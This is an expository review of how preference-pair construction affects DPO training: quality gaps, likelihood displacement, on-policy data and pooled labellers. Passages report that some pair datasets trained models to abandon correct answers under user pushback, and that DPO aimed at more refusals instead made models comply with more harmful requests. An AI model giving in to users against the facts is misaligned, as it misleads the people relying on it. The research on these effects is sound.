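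They also rebuilt the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, using the same prompts but taking responses from single pairs of models. In the original data, an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. Training on the original data raised the fine-tuned model's scores on four benchmarks by an average of 4.8 points, while training on the rebuilt data lowered them by an average of 0.1. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than with the original data.

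Those comparisons change both the number of models and the way of ranking them. A further test used nine models and no judge. In each pair, the chosen response came from the model with the higher benchmark scores. Compared with using a single pair of models, this raised the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B. It made little difference for two other models, and all four still did much worse than with judged data. Too little variety among the generators therefore explains part of the failure. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the harm is indirect.

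Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also matched OLMo 2's original preference data when they trained the 7-billion-parameter version. The studies used different generators, students and training settings, but none of these obviously explains a difference of five points.

### How Olmo 3 combined the two approaches

The developers of Olmo 3 first tried to improve their older preference data by using better models to write the responses. According to *Olmo 3*, this produced no gain, probably because all the responses were now so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and designed to keep a clear gap in quality did significantly better. Adding pairs of responses from one large and one small model improved results further, because the two kinds of pairs helped on different benchmarks.

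*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a final dataset with three parts. In 125,000 pairs, a response from Qwen3 32B is chosen over one from Qwen3 0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The rest are 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Chosen responses tend to be longer in both large groups, and in a fifth of the pairs the lengths differ by more than 500 tokens.

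Blank and colleagues found that the gap between the two Qwen models also trained models towards an unintended objective. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. This rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during Olmo 3's DPO stage. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs brought it down to 0.6 per cent.

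Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of each pair's ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. One would expect such a link because the formula for DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a power of the ratio between the two source models' probabilities.

Inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often (5.9 per cent) than rejected ones (6.4 per cent), and a search found no example of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. Training only on the judged pairs produced less than half of the increase, probably because their chosen responses came from many models, some of which give in less often. Supervised fine-tuning on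 the chosen responses also produced less than half of the increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

### Selecting pairs by gap or difficulty

If the gap matters, developers could keep only the pairs with the widest gaps. Earlier studies disagree about how wide the gap should be. Pan and colleagues cite two that favour large gaps and two that favour moderate ones, including *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025). They also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best of several responses with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

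Very small reward gaps are best avoided because, under the Bradley-Terry model, their labels are nearly random. By the inverse-square estimate used earlier for flipped labels, one label at a gap of 3 gives about 14 times as much evidence about which response is better as one at a gap of 0.5. But very wide gaps can also be uninformative. If the rejected response is gibberish, the label is certain to be right, but the model learns only to avoid gibberish, which it probably never wrote. Moderate gaps may therefore work best when wide gaps come from irrelevant faults, though wide gaps do no harm when the rejected response is a plausible mistake.

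Difficulty is a separate question from quality and the gap. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) warns of hidden risks in difficult examples. Geng and colleagues' two failed datasets are consistent with that warning, since an 8-billion-parameter model had to learn a fine distinction between responses it could not have written. These failures do not justify removing every small-gap pair, because a model may be able to learn a small gap between two ordinary responses.

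### Comparing public datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five public datasets with identical settings. A language model classified every prompt by task, difficulty and quality of wording, and a separate reward model scored both responses. In the four general datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80 per cent of the preference labels. Some of the disagreements are presumably near-ties or the reward model's mistakes, so the disagreement rate does not measure how many labels are flipped.

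They then built a mixture called UltraMix from all five. Its first version kept pairs that met these conditions:

- the prompt was well written and not trivially easy;
- the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one;
- the chosen response was outside the lowest-scoring quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for the programming dataset.

This gave 170,000 pairs, but models trained on them did poorly on programming and on following instructions. Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks.

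| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture is 30 per cent smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset but beat it on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Its rules select pairs that have a good chosen response and are ranked correctly, but they set no minimum gap between the two responses. The mixture also changed the prompts, the tasks and the variety of sources, so its gains don't clearly support Pan and colleagues. Djuhera and colleagues report that no single filter was enough.

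The HelpSteer results, however, suggest that the gap matters. Its chosen and rejected responses have similar scores, and it produced the smallest gain with Qwen and nearly the smallest with Llama. But the dataset is also small, and more than a third of its prompts are of average quality or worse, so the narrow gap may not be the cause.

The choice of tasks probably mattered as much as either kind of quality. Adding the last 3,000 pairs, less than 2 per cent of the data, raised Llama's average score by 0.7 points. The programming dataset raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7 per cent, but lowered it on a set of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. The overall score barely moved, so an average over benchmarks would hide this trade-off almost completely.

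### How far the two views agree

Both sides agree that a model learns nothing from a pair with no quality gap, and that widening the gap helps little once it is large enough. Pan and colleagues may have found such a small effect because all the gaps they tested were past the point where Geng and colleagues saw results level off. Nobody can check this directly, because one group measured gaps with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale.

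The disagreement about chosen responses may have a similar cause. Geng and colleagues saw the benefit of improving chosen responses fade once those responses were as good as the model's own. If most of the tiers that Pan and colleagues used were below that level, that would explain why improving the chosen responses helped. But neither the tier averages nor the benchmark results show where the starting model's own responses would have ranked.

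The consistency of the gap may matter too. When one model writes all the chosen responses and a weaker model from the same family writes all the rejected ones, the same differences recur in thousands of pairs, and the student can learn them as a direction to extrapolate along. Sorting responses from mixed sources into tiers gives a gap of the same average size, but the differences vary from prompt to prompt. The student then has less to extrapolate from and may depend more on the chosen text. This would also explain why data from a single pair of models passes on style and sycophancy so effectively.

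A decisive experiment would vary the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap separately, measuring both on the same scale. Researchers could score the Tülu 3 checkpoint's own responses, then select chosen responses that are clearly worse than those, about equal and clearly better. They would pair each level with gaps from nearly zero to very wide, keeping the prompts, the number of pairs and the difference in length the same. If the quality of the chosen responses limits what the model can learn, the trained model's score should follow that quality at every gap. If the model learns from the gap instead, training on even the worst chosen responses should improve it beyond their quality, up to some plateau.

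Each combination would need to be run with a fixed pair of generators, with many generators, and again with the student writing the rejected responses as it trains. Running all of these at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ would test the formula, which predicts much more extrapolation at the lower value when the rejected responses come from a fixed source and very little when they come from the student. The researchers should score helpfulness, instruction following and resistance to pressure separately, because the pairs in these studies often improved one quality while damaging another.

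## Pairs that do not represent the model's outputs or its users

A preference pair can be unrepresentative even if its chosen response is good, the gap between its two responses is clear and its label is correct. The responses may be unlike anything the model writes, so the label is not relevant to the model's real faults. The person who labelled the pair may also want something different from what many of the model's users want.

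### Responses the pairs leave out

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. In the dataset, A is preferred to B, and C never appears. One trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Another gives them 0.006, 0.001 and 0.993. In both models A is six times as probable as B, so the margin and the loss are the same, although the second model nearly always writes C.

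RLHF would score the two models differently even if all three responses had equal rewards. Its KL penalty is an average over all of the model's outputs, and it is 0.20 for the first model and 1.05 for the second. DPO's derivation starts from that penalty, but its loss applies the penalty only through the two responses in each pair.

Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim about unseen responses, stating as a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that is not in the data. A small calculation contradicts this. A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a training step raises the chosen response's logit by 0.5, lowers the rejected one's by 0.5 and leaves the unseen one's unchanged.

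| | Chosen (%) | Rejected (%) | Unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, before | 10.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| First case, after | 19.9 | 43.9 | 36.2 |
| Second case, before | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Second case, after | 73.3 | 4.5 | 22.2 |

Probabilities must sum to one, so the unseen response gains whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose in total, and loses whatever they gain. For small steps, the unseen response becomes more probable if the rejected response started out more probable than the chosen one, and less probable if it started out less probable.

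The theorem's proof avoids this by assuming that training can change each response's log-ratio independently. In the first case, that would leave probabilities of 0.165, 0.364 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.83. A weaker statement does hold if each response has its own logit. Training then leaves the odds between two unseen responses unchanged, so DPO cannot learn to favour the better one.

Even the weaker statement fails in a real network, because the same parameters produce every response. This is fortunate, since users mostly send new prompts, for which the training data contains no responses. The influence can be large. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings over two and got answers with 81. A milder version of the theorem's practical lesson still holds. DPO does affect responses outside the data, but there are no labels for checking whether the effect is good.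 Published guarantees for DPO reflect this. Most of them assume highly structured data, sufficient coverage of the possible responses, or data collected during training, according to *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

### When the chosen response loses probability

Training can also make the chosen response less probable. The loss still falls as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

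When DPO trains on one pair and each response has its own logit, the chosen response always gains probability, so displacement on a single pair must come from shared parameters. A network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden vector with that token's own vector. When both responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points that way.

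In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is $(-1,0)$, "Never" is $(-1.5,1)$ and "Yes" is $(1,0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector along $(0.5,-1)$.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before (%) | Probability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.50 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
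| Never (rejected) | −1.75 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Yes | +0.50 | 10.0 | 24.7 |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards agreement. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's logit, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to answer with one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

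For longer responses, their analysis leads to a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors as it reads through the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. To test the score, Razin and colleagues drew sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in its range and trained a model on each. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict these changes.

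In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. An AI judge marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. On more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred response in those pairs.

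DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No pair favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, but training the models to prefer one refusal over a similar one moved probability away from both, and some of it went to compliant answers.

These models are old, but the mechanism does not depend on their age, and it is a second reason to avoid pairs that are nearly tied. A pair like Vu and colleagues' example, two almost identical refusals to give out a senator's address, could do this damage.

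Razin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates the most. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which raises the chosen response's probability directly, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.
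- Replacing the pairs with responses that a variety of other models had written and people had labelled avoided displacement altogether.

The first remedy discards at least 85 per cent of the data, which may leave a developer with few pairs too little to train on. The second needs no filtering, and Li and colleagues included a similar term in SIPO in 2025. But displacement does not always need a remedy. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and the lost probability can go to another good one.

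### Whether the model should write its own pairs

On-policy pairs seem the natural fix for poor coverage because they consist of responses the model currently writes. Pan and colleagues tested a small amount of on-policy data by having the model write some of the rejected responses in their UltraFeedback data, while the chosen ones still came from other sources. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

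| Chosen responses | On-policy share (%) | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Good | 10 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Good | 20 | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Poor | 0 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Poor | 10 | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Poor | 20 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

A 10 per cent share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but cannot make up for bad ones. This is plausible because a rejected response can show the model what to avoid but not what to write instead.

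The second gain may be even smaller, because the paper reports the average quality of its medium tier for the poor set but the benchmark results of its low tier. Compared with the medium tier's result of 26.7, the gain is 1.0. The benefit also varied by task, and the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points for the good set. Doubling the share of on-policy data brought no further gain, and Pan and colleagues cite earlier work to warn that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

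An older argument for on-policy data comes from comparing DPO with reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, for the finding that a mismatch between the preference data and the base model hurts DPO more than PPO. One would expect this because PPO scores responses that the model has just written.

The refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs can also cause problems. All of its pairs were on-policy, which was part of the problem because a model that usually refuses will usually write two refusals. Two responses from the same model tend to be similar, which makes displacement more likely. Responses from different models are easier to tell apart, but their differences may have little to do with the faults of the model being trained.

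Recent results suggest that the second problem is often manageable. Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs and the UltraMix dataset both worked with stored responses instead of fresh samples. The clearest failures in the previous section involved rejected responses far better than anything the model could write, or pairs that differed consistently in style.

Off-policy pairs therefore seem to be enough when the model could plausibly write something like both responses and the pairs come from varied sources. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied these conditions while holding the labels fixed. A developer can check the first condition with little compute by calculating the probability the starting model assigns to each response. As a precaution with on-policy data, a developer can generate more than two responses to each prompt and pair ones that clearly differ, such as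 a refusal and a harmful answer.

### Pooling people who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people and treat them as the judgements of one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Training on all the students' pooled labels teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

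Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth +10 to the 20 per cent of students with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. The average value is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=+1.2$, so a developer who wants the highest average reward should mention it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, nearly all low-income students prefer the answer with the grant, as do 27 per cent of the others. The pooled share is

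$$0.2\,\sigma(10)+0.8\,\sigma(-1)=0.415$$

DPO fits that share, so the margin is $\log(0.415/0.585)=-0.34$, against the grant. If the information were worth +100 to low-income students, the average would rise to +19.2, but the margin would stay at −0.34. Like loss weighting, pooling people averages preference probabilities, with each group weighted by its share of the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here it means the average chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to another response from the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same ranking when data is unlimited. The Borda ranking would match people's rewards if everyone shared the same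 ones, but when groups differ and there are more than two responses, it also depends on which other responses are in the data.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size.

| Response | Reward, group A | Reward, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average, but it beats response 1 in only 50.2 per cent of pooled comparisons. Response 1 beats response 3 in 57 per cent, while response 2 beats it in only 52 per cent. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three figures, so DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that appear most often. If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the data and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks response 2 first, but if response 3 makes up 4 per cent, DPO ranks response 1 first. More data would not help, because the ranking depends on the mix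 of responses.

Pooling can also favour a compromise that no group strongly prefers. In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries (by 4 points over short ones), a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium ones first. The effect is small here, since medium summaries win only 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either alternative.

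Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases in Pew Research Center opinion polls, treating political groups as the population and survey answers as the responses. In 306 of 1,519 questions, about a fifth, a different mix of answers would have changed the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would have changed the winner. They calculated the rewards from how many people in each group picked each answer, so the rewards do not measure how strongly anyone felt.

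Better statistical methods cannot recover the average reward from anonymous labels. In the Pell Grant example, the average reward was +1.2, and 41.5 per cent of labels favoured the answer with the grant. The labels would be the same if every student found the information slightly unhelpful, with a reward of −0.34. Both papers prove general versions of this result.

Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's preferences vary independently and in the same way for every response, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, because a small group may have dangerous ones.

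### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the labeller was, affects the judgement. They tested it on Anthropic HH, where some labels concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The hidden factor in that dataset is which objective the label concerns, rather than who the labeller was, but the mathematics is the same.

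The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. The last column shows how accurately each model predicted which of two ordinary answers people found more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
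| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Range, using the average | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Range, using the low end | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Judging responses by the low end of their range roughly halved the failures of the single-score model but lowered accuracy by two points. Using the average made failures more common, so the benefit came from caution about disputed responses. The 2023 experiment tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. DPO has no direct equivalent, because its implicit reward is a single number.

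### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how badly a single reward model, trained on everyone's pooled preferences, serves a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In one example, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. RLHF on the pooled labels produced positive reviews without regard to length.

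Their method first learns several reward models with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which group each label came from and refitting each group's model. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons do not contain enough information to apply this rule. Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant undetermined in each group's rewards, and the choice of constant can change which group counts as worst off. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that omitting the grant is worth 0 to both groups. Mentioning it gives the richer students −1, which makes them the worst-off group, so under the rule the chatbot should omit it. Now add 20 to every reward of the richer students. Their choices stay the same, but the low-income students become the worst-off group, with 0 if the chatbot omits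 the grant and 10 if it mentions it, so the chatbot should now mention it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that use only each group's reward for the response itself, only weighted sums avoid this problem.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which uses regret instead. A group's regret is how far the result falls short of the best the group could have had. Added constants cancel in this difference. Mentioning the grant causes a regret of 1 for the richer students, and omitting it causes a regret of 10 for the others, so minimising the largest regret means mentioning it, whatever the constants. The survey also covers a method that minimises the loss of the worst-fitted group. This method is called GRPO but is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name described earlier. One weakness is that a group that labels at random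 can never have an average loss below 0.693, so it may dominate training.

### Corrections that need to know who labelled what

Shirali and colleagues prefer the average reward and ask how much a developer must know about the labellers to reach it. Their first correction needs only some pairs of labels that came from the same person. These make it possible to estimate $V$, the variance across people of the reward difference between two responses. Where ordinary DPO predicts a preference share of $\sigma(z)$, the corrected version predicts

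$$\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(z)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. For two equal groups with reward differences of 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 1. The true share is 59.8 per cent. DPO's formula gives 62.2 and the correction gives 59.4, which is much closer.

The correction fails when people disagree strongly. In the Pell Grant example, the variance is 19.4 and the formula predicts an impossible share of −16 per cent. Shirali and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number to keep training stable, but the prediction is still wrong. The method therefore works best where pooling does the least harm. Still, in a simulation with 40 possible responses, it moved the model away from an unpopular compromise and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

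Their second correction assumes that one member of every group labels each pair, and it trains only on pairs where all of them agree. For two groups of equal size with reward differences of 6 and −2, the average is 2, but pooled labels, like loss weighting, give a margin of 0.23. The two labellers both prefer the first response 11.9 per cent of the time and both prefer the second 0.2 per cent of the time, a ratio of $e^{4}$, or 55 to 1. The exponent is the sum of the two reward differences, and dividing it by the number of groups gives exactly the average, 2.

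Unanimous labels thus reveal the average reward, but using only these labels discards 88 per cent of the labelled pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no DPO-style loss can use the discarded pairs and still guarantee reaching the right model.

They tested this second correction with Llama 3 8B on Anthropic HH, using three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. With the correction, DPO ranked 71.7 per cent of test pairs in the order given by the true average reward, up from 67.4 per cent. The simulation drew new labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, which real labellers would hardly tolerate. Ordinary reward models trained on the same pooled labels already ranked 89.6 per cent of pairs correctly, so the choice between DPO and a reward model mattered far more here than the correction.

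The researchers suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the pairs using those averages and then running DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer must know the groups and pay for the extra models.

### Finding groups without names

Some newer work tries to discover the groups from the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that use EM to infer hidden types of people and train a separate model for each type. Shirali and colleagues criticise one of these methods, EM-DPO, for being complex and lacking guarantees, and note that it can identify the types only under additional assumptions.

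Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that comparisons of two responses may not be enough to separate hidden groups, but that labels covering three responses at once can be. This explains part of the difficulty. It also fits Shirali and colleagues' first correction, because a ranking of three responses links several comparisons to the same person, which anonymous pairs do not.

MixDPO, a 2026 method by Imai and colleagues, models the population as a distribution of sensitivities to reward, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). If every sensitivity is positive, everyone in the model ranks the responses in the same order, and people differ only in how consistently they follow it. Such a model could describe a mix of careful and careless labellers, but not students who want opposite things.

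A split vote does not prove that groups exist. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (October 2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise labels reflects lasting differences between people or the lack of any option besides the two responses. If half the labels favour each response, there may be two opposed camps, or everyone may be indifferent and forced to choose. A developer might offer two models to serve opposed camps, but if everyone is indifferent, one model is enough and the pair is best left out.

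Labels also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had Americans rate pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, either as text or read aloud. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 is perfect, while the average of about nine people's ratings had a reliability of 0.74 and 0.81. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of the mismatch is noise in close calls, since readers and listeners agreed more often when the ratings were further apart. Even so, developers should be wary of training a voice assistant on pairs that people judged by reading.

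Adding an anonymous labeller code and a tie option to the labelling form would make these cases easier to separate. The code links judgements by the same person, and the tie option distinguishes labellers who have no preference from those who disagree with each other. Both are easy to record during labelling, but neither can be reconstructed from a finished dataset of winners and losers.
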